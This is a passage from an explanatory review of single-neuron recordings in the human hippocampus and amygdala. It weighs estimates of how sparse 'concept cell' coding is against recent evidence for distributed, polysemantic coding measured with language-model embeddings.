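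These figures are only an illustration, because the 13% comes from testing sessions and the argument needs pictures that were not selected for the responses they produce. Screening sessions come closer to meeting that requirement. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, published graphs of how many pictures each unit responded to, and Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, read the counts off them. By these counts, 412 of 3,278 units responded to at least one of about 97 pictures, slightly more than the 398 units reported as selective in the original paper. The hit rate was therefore already high, at 12.6%, before pictures were selected for the responses they produced, and using it changes the estimate from 15 things per neuron to 14.

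The choice of familiar pictures is still a good explanation for part of it. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues describe a study in which neurons were most likely to respond to pictures of the patients themselves, their families and the researchers who worked with them, followed by celebrities and then unfamiliar faces. The number of neurons that respond to a person seems to depend on how much that person matters to the patient. An average over relatives and celebrities will therefore overstate the number for the thousands of less important things a patient could recognise.

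### One sparseness for every neuron

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). They used Bayesian inference, first treating every sparseness between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updating these probabilities with data.

If a single neuron responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the average of its revised distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). A neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures therefore has an estimated sparseness of about 1%, and a neuron that responds to one of them about 2%. The 1% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, because half an hour without a response hardly distinguishes a neuron that responds to one thing in 200 from a neuron that responds to one thing in 10,000. The first has a 61% chance of responding to none of 100 random pictures, and the second has a 99% chance.

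Waydo and colleagues considered all the units in a session together, counting the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures to which at least one unit responded. For each of 34 sessions, with 1,425 units from 11 patients in total, they calculated a curve showing how probable each sparseness was, then averaged the curves. With the 2005 study's threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the average curve peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it peaks at 0.70% and has a mean of 1.2%. They conclude that the true sparseness probably lies between 0.2% and 1%.

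The calculation assumes that neurons respond independently, that all have the same sparseness, and that every recorded neuron helps to represent objects. If the last assumption is wrong, a neuron with some other function would look like an extremely selective one. To test the effect of this assumption, the researchers repeated the analysis without half of the unresponsive units, and the mean sparseness rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. They describe the possible bias as small, but correcting for it in this way would raise the estimated number of things each neuron responds to by two thirds.

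The medial temporal lobes of the two hemispheres contain about a billion neurons. At a sparseness of 0.54%, about five million of them respond to a typical picture, and at 0.23%, a little over two million do. Waydo and colleagues then used the psychologist Irving Biederman's estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of these objects.

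Later accounts often repeat the range of 50 to 150, sometimes next to a figure that does not fit it. Rey and colleagues write in their review that fewer than a million neurons represent a given concept and that each neuron helps encode 50 to 150 concepts. But a million neurons in a billion is 0.1%, and at that sparseness a neuron would respond to only 10 to 30 of Biederman's objects. The figures from Quian Quiroga's group in Discover (2009) are closer to consistent, with about 0.1% of neurons, or a million, responding to each image and each neuron responding to a few dozen images.

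The estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron also depends on what the neurons signal. Waydo and colleagues point out that the cells might signal that a thing is familiar or that the patient saw it recently. The memory system might track only a few hundred things at a time, and a neuron with the same sparseness would then respond to just one or a few of them. This is the same possibility as the repertoire of about 700 things in the hit-rate calculation. The sparseness would still be below 1%, but it would be wrong to conclude that each neuron stands for dozens of objects.

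A more serious problem is that no single sparseness fits the sessions. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, and 7.9 units responded to a total of 16.4 pictures. If every unit had a sparseness of 0.54%, we would expect responses to 17.9 pictures, which is about right, but from 15.9 units, which is about twice the actual number. A sparseness of 0.23% gives about the right number of units (7.7) but only half the right number of pictures (8.1). In the sessions, a small number of units produced a large share of the responses.

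### Neurons with very different sparseness

The physicists Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, drop the assumption that all neurons are alike. They allow sparseness to vary from neuron to neuron, and write D(a) for the share of neurons with sparseness *a*. The chance that a random neuron responds to exactly *n* of *p* pictures is then

P(n) = ∫ D(a) · [p! / (n! (p − n)!)] · aⁿ · (1 − a)^(p − n) da

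The expression after D(a) is the probability that a neuron with sparseness *a* responds to *n* pictures, and the integral averages this probability over all the neurons. If researchers know how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, they can look for the D(a) that best explains the counts. This method assumes that the neurons and the pictures are random samples, but not that neurons respond independently of one another.

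Collins and Jin concluded that about 5% of the neurons respond to about 4% of pictures, and the other 95% to about 0.02%. These values are unreliable because Collins and Jin misread the 2005 paper. They thought its 51 units had each responded to just one screening picture, but 51 is the number of units that passed the invariance test in the testing sessions. Magyar and Collins repeated the analysis with the full counts from the screening sessions of Mormann and colleagues. The table gives the counts for the 1,194 units in the hippocampus and the counts expected under each model, which are calculated from the paper's rounded values.

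| Number of pictures a unit responded to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units observed | 1,019 | 113 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| Expected if all units have a sparseness of 0.26% | 928 | 235 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected with two groups of units | 1,024 | 113 | 23 | 16 | 18 |

In a one-group model, where all units have the same sparseness, hardly any would respond to three or more pictures, but 32 did. In the two-group model, 6% of the units each respond to 2.6% of the pictures, and the other 94% each respond to 0.1%. A standard measure of misfit is 510 for the one-group model, compared with about 4 expected if the model were correct. For the two-group model it is 2.3, compared with about 2 expected. The two-group model also fits the data from the entorhinal cortex well, but it fits the amygdala data less well and the parahippocampal cortex data badly.

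Some of these units were multi-units. Magyar and Collins tried to correct for this by assuming that 34% of the units were single cells, as in the 2005 data, and that the rest were pairs. Under this assumption, the broadly responsive group shrinks to 4% of hippocampal neurons and the sparseness of the majority falls to 0.06%, which makes the contrast between the groups stronger.

The number of neurons that respond to a typical picture depends only on the average sparseness, which is about 0.29% for the units in all four regions together. That is about three million neurons in a billion, within the range that Waydo and colleagues gave. But the earlier estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron fits neither group in the hippocampus. With the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a neuron in the selective majority would respond to 10 to 30 of them, and one in the minority to 260 to 780.

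Most hippocampal neurons are very selective, but most responses come from neurons that are not. Of the 304 responses from hippocampal units, 191 (63%) came from the 62 units that responded to two or more pictures. The true share could be lower, since some of the 62 units may contain two selective cells. Still, many of the neurons that fire when a patient looks at a picture of Aniston will also fire to other people or things in the set. An experimenter looking for the most selective cell will find one like the cell described in 2005, but that cell may be unusual among the neurons responding to the same picture.

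### Why selective neurons might need less selective ones

Collins and Jin argue that a brain with grandmother cells would also need neurons that use a distributed code. People can perceive and describe faces they have never seen before, and there are far more possible faces than neurons, so each face cannot have its own neuron. Earlier measurements suggested that each hippocampal neuron carries about 0.3 bits of independent information, so 300 neurons with a distributed code could distinguish about 2^100 faces. Only the faces a person remembers could have their own neurons, and those neurons would take their input from the distributed code.

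Collins and Jin also reply to Rolls's objection that a localist code needs a new neuron for every new object. They argue that this objection is only about how many patterns a set of neurons can form. A person who recognises a friend also remembers details such as the friend's name, job and family, and this information has to be stored in synapses, the connections between neurons. Collins and Jin estimate that a synapse stores about one bit and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If a memory contains 10,000 bits, then 5,000 memories need 50 million synapses, as many as 5,000 neurons have. The brain would then need about one neuron per memory in any case, so using one neuron to stand for each memory would require few extra neurons. The argument depends on memories containing that much information. For memories with much less content, Collins and Jin accept that letting neurons take part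 in several memories would save neurons.

The finding of two groups fits this account but is weak evidence for it. Magyar and Collins note that several groups with similar sparseness would produce nearly the same counts as one, so the data show only that a few neurons respond to several percent of the pictures and a much larger number respond far more rarely. The groups also need not be different kinds of cell. If the researchers had used musical tunes instead of pictures of celebrities, some neurons in the selective majority might have responded often, and some in the minority might not have responded. A simpler explanation would be that the broadly responsive cells are interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours. The review by Rey and colleagues reports that interneurons tend to respond to more stimuli, but Magyar and Collins doubt that the two groups correspond directly to interneurons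 and pyramidal cells, the other main cell type.

More pictures would make the two groups easier to distinguish. Collins and Jin calculate that with 500 pictures, the broadly responsive neurons would mostly respond to around 20 each, while nearly all responsive neurons from the selective group would still respond to only one. The counts would then have two separate peaks. With only 20 pictures, their model predicts that 15% of the neurons that respond will come from the selective group, although it makes up 95% of all the neurons recorded. They compare this with an experiment that used 20 faces and found 14 responsive neurons in monkeys. Two of these responded to one face in the way a grandmother cell would, which is the number the model predicts. They acknowledge that the exact match is luck, since the species and methods were different. But the comparison shows that an experiment can find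 mostly distributed coding among the neurons that respond, even if most neurons in the region are highly selective.

### Sparseness measured in other ways

Waydo and colleagues contrast their estimate of less than 1% with a value of about 33% from a visual area in monkeys. Much of the difference may come from how each group measured sparseness. The monkey figure uses the measure of Rolls and Treves, which takes account of every spike, while the human figure includes only responses above a high threshold.

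Magyar and Collins show that the two measures can differ greatly for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second to one stimulus in 1,000, and its rate for the other 999 averages one spike per second, with a standard deviation of one. The share of stimuli that produce a strong response is 0.1%. The mean rate is 1.009 and the mean squared rate is 2.098, so the Rolls–Treves value is about 0.49. Without the strong response, it would be 0.50. For such a neuron, the Rolls–Treves measure describes the variation in weak background firing and is almost unaffected by the strong response. So the reported average of 0.34 for neurons in the monkey hippocampus doesn't show that those neurons are unselective. Using a threshold has a different drawback, since it discards any information that other neurons might get from the weak firing.

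A 2024 preprint, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, uses yet another definition. It describes a program that used the firing of hippocampal neurons in 24 people to learn to identify which of five picture categories a person was dealing with in a memory task. For each category, between 19% and 28% of the neurons on average made no contribution to the program's decision. The preprint concludes that the code is distributed. This is compatible with a sparseness of 0.3%, because a category covers many people or things, and a neuron can help the program identify it by firing slightly more or less than usual, without crossing a threshold of five standard deviations.

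### What the counts cannot determine

The largest uncertainty comes from neurons that the electrodes do not detect. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that a tetrode, an electrode with four wires, has 120 to 140 neurons within recording range in one part of the hippocampus, but researchers typically identify one to five units per electrode. If the missing neurons are healthy and did not fire, they belong in the total. In the 2014 analysis, if the true number of neurons is K times the number detected, the sparseness of the broadly responsive group stays the same, because nearly all its members respond to something and are therefore detected. That group's share of all neurons falls by a factor of K, and so does the sparseness of the selective majority.

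Collins and Jin put K at about 30. Magyar and Collins mention values up to about 10 and do not choose one. The correction also assumes that the undetected neurons belong to the same system as the detected ones, and nobody knows whether they do. Thorpe suggests they might, because a neuron's spontaneous firing may drop almost to zero when it becomes very selective, which would allow it to keep a memory for decades. If he is right, recordings are most likely to miss the neurons that are most like grandmother cells. But we would also expect a neuron to stay silent throughout an experiment if it had nothing to do with recognising people or things.

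The stimuli that researchers did not use cause a similar problem. A neuron that responds to one thing in 1,000 has a 90% chance of ignoring 100 random pictures, so the data contain almost no information about any one neuron in the selective majority. They give only an average over about a thousand such neurons. If every neuron in that majority responded to 0.1% of things, the counts would be nearly the same as if half responded to 0.2% and half to nothing. To measure the sparseness of one such neuron directly, researchers would need thousands of pictures of different things. The average also applies only to the class of pictures in the experiment. If neurons that respond to celebrities are common where surgeons place electrodes, an estimate based on celebrities will be too high for everything else a patient knows.

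A third unknown is the number of concepts. Magyar and Collins relate it to sparseness as follows:

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total number of concepts

If only one concept is active at a time, the number of concepts per neuron is the sparseness multiplied by the total number of concepts. The table shows the result for several of the values above. The last two rows use 0.06% divided by K.

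| Sparseness | 10,000 concepts | 30,000 concepts | 1,000,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% (all units alike, Waydo and colleagues) | 54 | 162 | 5,400 |
| 0.06% (selective majority in the hippocampus, Magyar and Collins) | 6 | 18 | 600 |
| 0.006% (the same, K = 10) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 60 |
| 0.002% (the same, K = 30) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 |

A value below 1 means that some neurons would respond to none of the concepts, and the rest could respond to just one each. So the same recordings are compatible with neurons that respond to one concept or to thousands, depending on two numbers that the recordings do not measure.

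Magyar and Collins think the right-hand column is the most realistic. Biederman's figure covers types of object, but the hippocampus also deals with events, and people can remember thousands of pictures seen in a single day. They conclude that even a sparseness of 0.06% is far too high for a code in which each neuron stands for one concept and only one concept is active at a time. Collins and Jin had been more favourable to grandmother cells, partly because they used K = 30 and assumed that the hippocampus might hold only about a year's worth of memories.

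The formula contains the product of concepts per neuron and concepts active at once, and the two cannot be separated using response counts alone. With a million concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the product is 600. Each neuron might stand for 600 unrelated concepts, or it might stand for only one, with a picture of Aniston activating 600 concepts at once, among them her co-stars, her films and particular evenings in front of the television. In the second case, a neuron for one remembered episode of *Friends* would fire to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, and an experimenter counting people would count two responses, although the neuron stands for one concept. To distinguish the cases, experimenters have to find out whether the things that activate a neuron are related in the patient's memory.

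## What larger and less selected sets of stimuli show

When a neuron responds to two people, they may be linked in the patient's memory, for example by a film in which both appeared, or they may simply look alike. Researchers who use picture screening usually look for a link in memory. Screening is a poor way to tell which explanation is right, because it focuses on the few pictures that a patient's neurons happened to respond to. Researchers can instead choose a large set of stimuli without regard to any cell's responses, present the same set to every patient, and then work out what the stimuli that drive each neuron have in common.

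### Faces that look alike

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Patients saw each photograph for one second and pressed a button if it was the same as the one before. Apart from these repeats, each photograph appeared once. The researchers recorded 2,082 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus and analysed the 1,577 that fired more than 0.15 spikes per second on average.

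Cao and colleagues counted a neuron as an *identity neuron* if its firing differed significantly between the 50 people and its average response to at least one of them was two standard deviations above its mean response to all of them. Of the 155 identity neurons, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, 2.5 on average. That makes about 306 responses among 78,850 possible neuron-person pairs, or 0.4%, which is close to the estimates from picture screening, so the larger set did not reveal a denser code for people. It did allow them to ask why two thirds of the identity neurons responded to more than one person.

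They answered this with a map of faces:

1. They ran every photograph through an artificial network that had learned to recognise faces, and noted the activity of the units in one of its layers.
2. They used t-SNE, a method that places items on a flat map so that items with similar activity lie close together. The patients' neurons played no part in making the map.
3. For each neuron, they marked how strongly it fired to each face on the map and smoothed the marks into a continuous surface.
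4. They shuffled the neuron's responses among the faces 1,000 times and looked for a sufficiently large region where the real surface was higher than chance would allow.

In the network's last layers, photographs of the same person lie close together on the map, as do people with similar features such as skin tone and face shape. Of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, 42 responded only to people within a single region. Cao and colleagues call this *region-based feature coding*. Such a neuron fires more to faces in one part of the map than to faces around it. In the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, by contrast, many neurons follow an axis, so their firing rises steadily as a face changes in one direction. This axis model explained no more of the patients' neurons than expected by chance.

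Some neurons also had regions on maps made from earlier layers, where photographs of one person do not lie together. Such a neuron responds to certain photographs of several people but not to others of the same people, so it does not track identity. In each of six layers, between 114 and 166 neurons had a region (7% to 11% of those analysed). Three quarters of these feature neurons were not identity neurons.

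If a neuron's region describes more than the 500 photographs used to find it, a new face inside the region should drive the neuron more than a new face outside it. To test this, Cao and colleagues showed many of the same neurons 144 photographs of twins, parents, children and spouses whom the patients had never seen. For 26 of 146 feature neurons, some of the new faces fell inside the region, and those faces drew significantly stronger responses than the others. The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers tested for it only in the expected direction. This is still their best evidence, because they found the regions from the responses to the celebrities alone, although the strangers' faces helped shape the map on which they drew the regions. In a separate experiment with 300 computer-generated faces, 61 of 658 neurons had a region on a map made from the settings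 that generated the faces.

### Looks or associations

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject the claim that these neurons encode visual features. They object that each photograph appeared only once and that two standard deviations is a weak criterion, so many of the responses may be false positives. The concern about false positives has some force, since about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass the first test for an identity neuron by chance, half as many as Cao and colleagues found. The second test would remove few of these, because if a neuron's average responses to 50 people vary at random, about one of the 50 will be two standard deviations above the mean. Showing each photograph only once matters less, since each person appeared in ten photographs. False positives would not by themselves favour people who look alike, so they do not explain why so many of the neurons responded only to people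 in one region.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find that the regions are arbitrary in shape, with many weak responses inside them and many strong ones outside. Because each face was shown only once, we would expect some of this scatter even if a neuron's responses really did depend on whether a face fell in its region. But the scatter is consistent with the small effect for new faces, and it means that nobody could tell much about a face from one of these neurons alone.

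Their third objection is that the neurons respond too late to be involved in perception. The 438 ms latency they cite is for neurons that responded to a single person. Cao and colleagues reported 264 ms for neurons that responded to people who shared a region, and 387 ms for neurons that responded to people the patients considered related. They take this order as a sign that the medial temporal lobe first receives visual features and then builds a representation of the person from them. The timing fits that account, but it doesn't show that the earlier neurons pass information to the later ones.

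The most serious objection is that people who look alike also tend to be associated with each other. Cao and colleagues had five patients rate how associated each pair of celebrities was and how alike they looked, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Among 40 people without electrodes it was 0.52. For the 62 neurons from these patients that responded to several people, the researchers compared pairs in which both people drove the neuron with pairs in which only one did. The two kinds of pair differed only in visual similarity for 16 neurons, only in association for six, in both for 21, and in neither for 19. So for the largest group, the comparison cannot show which kind of similarity matters.

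The strangers and the generated faces are the best answer to this objection, because patients could not know anything about them. Still, a stranger's face might remind a patient of a celebrity, and a concept cell for that celebrity might then fire faintly, which would produce a small effect that depends on looks. In the 2005 study, a multi-unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House also fired to a temple that the patient had mistaken for it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga do not make this argument.

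They do describe a cell that the face map could not explain. It fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. Mr. T and Lundgren do not look alike, and a map of faces does not include written names. Cao and colleagues found a few such neurons themselves. Their finding about faces matters most for cells whose only known responses are to photographs. In 2005, only eight of 132 responsive units were known to respond to a name as well, and some of the others might respond to a kind of face.

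The design was also biased against concept cells. Suppose a cell fires five spikes to each of the ten photographs of one celebrity and is otherwise silent. It would fire 50 spikes in about 13.5 minutes, or 0.06 per second, which is below Cao and colleagues' cut-off of 0.15. To be included, it would have to fire about 12 spikes per photograph. The Jennifer Aniston cell had a baseline of almost zero, so their sample probably contains few cells like it.

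### Whether repetition makes neurons look selective

In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) suspected that seeing the same pictures repeatedly might make neurons more selective. They therefore showed each object once, in a single, more natural session, while recording 432 neurons in patients' hippocampus and amygdala. On average, a neuron encoded 28% of the objects, and more neurons encoded several objects than encoded only one.

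This is about 50 times the estimate by Waydo and colleagues. Different definitions of a response probably account for much of the gap, as they did for the monkey recordings. There is evidence against the idea that repetition creates the selectivity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite recordings in which concept cells responded to the first showing of a stimulus, which would not happen if the experiment had gradually recruited them.

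### The meanings of words in continuous speech

Recorded speech contains thousands of words that nobody chose for the experiment, so it can test neurons more broadly than a fixed set of pictures. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine have used it to study how neurons in the hippocampus represent what words mean. They rely on *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how different the words are in meaning. A contextual model such as BERT gives "bank" a list that depends on the sentence, while a simpler model such as Word2Vec always gives it the same list.

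Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories. For each pair of words, the researchers compared the distance between the two embeddings with the distance between the two patterns of firing across the neurons. With contextual embeddings, pairs with more distant meanings also had more distant firing patterns. The relationship reversed with non-contextual embeddings, and it also reversed with contextual embeddings among words with very similar meanings. Franch and colleagues suggest that giving near-synonyms more distinct firing patterns prevents confusion between them. That may be right, but the sign of the main result still depends on which artificial model supplies the distances.

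Bilingual people provide a stricter test of whether a neuron represents a concept or a word, because a neuron that represents the concept of a dog should fire to both "dog" and "perro". *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Cell*, with four patients who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. They listened to about two hours of matched stories in each language, read short phrases aloud and held conversations. A few percent of the neurons responded alike to a word and its translation. One of these fired a lot to both "friends" and "amigos" and little to "and" and "y". This is a weak test for a concept cell, since a neuron that fired to all nouns in both languages would show the same pattern.

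Most neurons had different preferences in the two languages, yet the distances between words were similar in both. An invented example with two neurons shows how both can be true. The numbers are firing rates in spikes per second.

| Meaning | Neuron 1, English | Neuron 2, English | Neuron 1, Spanish | Neuron 2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Dog | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Galaxy | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

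In English, neuron 1 fires to animals but hardly at all to the galaxy, and neuron 2 barely distinguishes them. In Spanish, the two neurons swap roles. But if we plot each pair of firing rates as a point, the distance from cat to dog is 1.4 in both languages, from cat to galaxy 8, and from dog to galaxy 7.1. The Spanish points are the English points rotated by a quarter turn. In such a code, neither neuron means "animal" in both languages, but together they represent the same relationships. Yan proposes that the rotation keeps the languages from interfering with each other. According to the abstract of the study's preprint, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, a multilingual language model shows the same arrangement. Yan also notes that the study was limited to four people and two related languages.

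If most hippocampal neurons work this way, researchers cannot assign a meaning to each one. The cells that fire to both a person's photograph and name could be exceptions, as they were in the 2005 sample.

### The 2026 polysemanticity preprint

Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, make the most direct case against a code of concept cells. They describe a study by the same laboratory, posted as a preprint in May 2026, that recorded 498 hippocampal neurons while 15 patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Together, the stories contained 7,346 words and lasted 47 minutes. The researchers concluded that each neuron responds to several unrelated words, as polysemantic units do in artificial networks.

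They analysed only nouns. For each neuron, they fitted an *encoding model*, which predicts the neuron's response to a word from the word's embedding. They took the embeddings from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and reduced each one to 100 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₀. The model bases its prediction on the sum

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where the weights b₁ to b₁₀₀ describe the neuron's tuning. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the model does not merely fit noise. The researchers scored each model on data they had held back, against a model that predicted the same response to every word.

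They could decode individual words from the activity of the whole group of neurons. The distances between firing patterns also correlated with the distances between the words' embeddings, and the correlation grew as they included more neurons. They then found 13 groups of words to which the neurons responded similarly, which they call *modules*. If neurons specialised in topics, the top words of a module should be close in meaning. The top words were significantly closer than randomly chosen words in one module, no closer than chance in eight, and significantly further apart in four. But each module is a weighted combination of the whole population, so this result does not show which words any one neuron responds to most.

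Yan and Hayden used the encoding models to predict single neurons' responses to 50,000 nouns. The predictions for a neuron typically peaked in several separate areas of meaning, and the peaks were more evenly spaced than expected by chance. Yan and Hayden also measured how far apart in meaning each neuron's 10 to 100 most preferred nouns were. More neurons than expected had preferred nouns that were further apart than random nouns.

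Tuning also changed with context. In all 15 patients, a neuron's preferences differed more between two stories than between two halves of the same story. About a quarter of the neurons seemed to carry no information about words until the model accounted for the effect of preceding words on their tuning. The distances between words that appeared in two stories were more stable, with a correlation of 0.21 between stories, compared with zero for mismatched words. This is clearly above chance but well below what a fixed map of meaning would produce, though noise in the recordings would also lower the correlation.

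### What the comparison with simulated concept cells rules out

Yan and Hayden ran the same analyses on simulated concept cells, which they based on the work of Waydo and colleagues. They used ten levels of sparseness between 0.2% and 1%. The real neurons differed from the simulated ones on every measure:

| Measure | Real neurons | Simulated concept cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sparseness (1 = fires to a single word, 0 = fires equally to all) | 0.369 on average | Much more selective |
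| Entropy (1 = fires equally to all words, 0 = fires to a single word) | 0.910 on average | Much lower |
| Information per word | Higher | Lower |
| Correlation between firing distances and embedding distances | Grows with the number of neurons | Near zero |

Lifetime sparseness runs in the opposite direction to the Rolls–Treves value *a*. If the study used the usual rescaling, its value of 0.369 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.63, nearly the same as the 0.65 that Rolls reported for the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. The hippocampal neurons would then have responded to words about as broadly as those visual neurons respond to pictures.

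Two of the other differences follow from the definition of a concept cell. A cell that responds perfectly reliably to one word in 200 would be silent nearly all the time, so it would convey only 0.045 bits per word on average, although when it fired it would rule out 99.5% of the words. A broadly tuned neuron gives a little information about every word. A low average therefore results from selectivity and does not make such a cell less useful for its own concept.

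A similar argument applies to the correlation with meaning. If 498 simulated cells each respond to 1% of words, about five of them respond to any one word. If they respond independently of one another, as Waydo and colleagues assumed, two words almost never share a cell. The responses to any two words then differ by about the same amount, however close the words are in meaning. But the responses of recorded concept cells do depend on meaning, as with the cell that fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. In Arruda and Quian Quiroga's theory, the groups of cells for related things overlap. A fairer simulation would give related words some cells in common.

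More importantly, the comparison tests whether all the recorded neurons are concept cells, which nobody claims. In the sleep study by Niediek and colleagues, 86 of 1,415 units (6%) qualified. The same share of 498 neurons would be 30. If those 30 had the most selective score possible, 1, and the other 468 averaged 0.33, the mean would be 0.37, in line with the reported value and only 0.04 higher than without the 30 cells. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.305. The entropy values had a standard deviation of 0.130, although their mean was only 0.09 below the maximum. Some neurons must therefore have been much more selective than the average suggests. Any concept cells would be among those neurons, but a high score alone would not identify them, because a neuron that hardly fired could also get one.

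### Few repetitions and predicted responses

Picture screening typically shows each picture six times, but in ordinary speech most nouns come up only a few times. Yan and Hayden had to limit their analysis of repeated words to nouns that occurred at least five times. The words also came at 2.6 per second, so each lasted about 0.4 seconds. Responses to pictures in this region start about 0.3 seconds after the picture appears. If responses to spoken words are as slow, much of the firing that a word causes occurs during the next one.

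Noise from single showings can work against Yan and Hayden's conclusion. A neuron that ignored words and fired at random, averaging 0.5 spikes per word, would be silent on most words. If each word were shown once, its sparseness score would be 0.67, so it would look quite selective. If its responses were averaged over six showings of each word, the score would be 0.25. If this noise has affected the reported 0.369, the true responses are even broader.

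The predicted responses are biased in the other direction. The patients heard 7,346 words, so they never heard at least 85% of the 50,000 nouns. The peaks in a neuron's tuning come mostly from the model, and the model's form limits their shape. A weighted sum gives similar values to words with similar embeddings, so it can hardly describe a neuron that fires to "Paris" and ignores every other city. A concept cell for Paris might have fired three times in the recordings, which would have given the model almost no data to fit. If all the mentions of Paris fell in the part of the data used to fit the model, the held-back data could not show the cell's tuning, and the analysis would probably classify the cell as having none.

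In the model, a simple preference can also look like several unrelated ones. The weights define one direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the neuron's favourite words are those that lie furthest along it. Suppose two words each have a similarity of 0.3 to that direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and have nothing else in common. Their similarity to each other is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so someone reading the list of favourites would see no obvious connection between them.

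This explains why favourite words might look unrelated but not why they would be further apart than random words. The choice of baseline may contribute to that result. A weighted sum favours words with unusual embeddings, which can be far from one another as well as from typical words. The right comparison would therefore be with the top words for random sets of weights, not with random nouns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks represent features, cites a 2021 finding from research on language models that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. Researchers who don't know what random weights would produce can therefore read too much into top words that look related, or into ones that look unrelated.

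Ridge regression might favour a distributed code because it spreads weight over many dimensions, so Yan and Hayden repeated the analysis with a method that sets most weights to zero. Their results did not change. But the second method, like ridge regression, predicts responses from a weighted sum of properties of the word, so it does not address the concerns about words the patients never heard.

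### From several meanings to superposition

Yan and Hayden argue that polysemantic neurons support the idea that the brain uses superposition. They point out that superposition works well when there are a huge number of concepts and few occur at once, as in language.

These data do not establish superposition. As the review points out, a unit can respond to several unrelated things even when the features' directions are at right angles. Suppose one feature makes two neurons fire more, and another makes the first fire more and the second fire less. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. Demonstrating superposition would require showing that the hippocampus represents more features than it has neurons, which a sample of 498 neurons out of millions cannot do. According to the review, nobody has measured how much superposition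 and this alternative each contribute to polysemanticity, even in a trained artificial network, where every unit is accessible.

Another possible explanation for the effects of context is what neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*, in which a neuron responds to a combination of conditions, such as a particular word after a particular phrase. The review distinguishes this from responding to several unrelated properties. A neuron whose response to "bank" depends on the previous sentence may be combining two pieces of information rather than storing unrelated concepts in the same place.

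### Whether both kinds of cell can exist together

Yan and Hayden suggest that concept cells lie at one end of a continuum, and that the task influences which end researchers see. Isolated pictures of familiar things favour cells with one meaning, while natural speech, in which thousands of concepts pass quickly, favours polysemantic ones. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's theory predicts another difference between these tasks, because concept cells should respond most to people and places that matter to the patient, and a stranger's story consists mainly of ordinary nouns. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found hippocampal cells that were selective for particular nouns during reading, so language itself does not prevent selective responses.

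Different groups of cells in the hippocampus may also have different roles. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate populations in the medial temporal lobe act together when a person remembers an item in its context. If some cells represent the item and others the context, an average over all the neurons in a region would describe neither group. Yan and Hayden's finding that tuning shifts between stories may hold for most neurons but not for a minority.

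*Coding of episodic memory in the human hippocampus* (Wixted, Goldinger and colleagues, 2018) also used ordinary words and did not search for one that each cell preferred. Twenty patients saw a long series of words and said whether they had already seen each one. In the left hippocampus, a small fraction of neurons fired strongly to any given repeated word, with different neurons responding to different words. Most of the other neurons fired less than they did to new words. The code was therefore sparse even though the words had no special importance for the patients.

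The two results need not conflict, because Wixted and colleagues looked for a signal that a particular word had occurred before, while Yan and Hayden looked for firing that varies with a word's meaning. A neuron could do both, changing its firing slightly with meaning and occasionally bursting in response to a word it helped to store. The encoding model would pick up the small changes and treat the bursts as noise, and analyses that look for rare strong responses would do the reverse.

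No published study has tested a well-characterised concept cell with both pictures and spoken stories. Researchers could screen a patient's neurons with pictures, then play stories that mention the people and things the cells responded to, many times and in different contexts. If the Aniston cell had fired each time her name came up in an hour of speech and otherwise stayed quiet, it would be a concept cell within a mostly distributed population. If it had also fired reliably to a dozen unrelated nouns, the 80 pictures it did not respond to in 2005 would have been too few to reveal its other meanings.

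## The argument over grandmother cells

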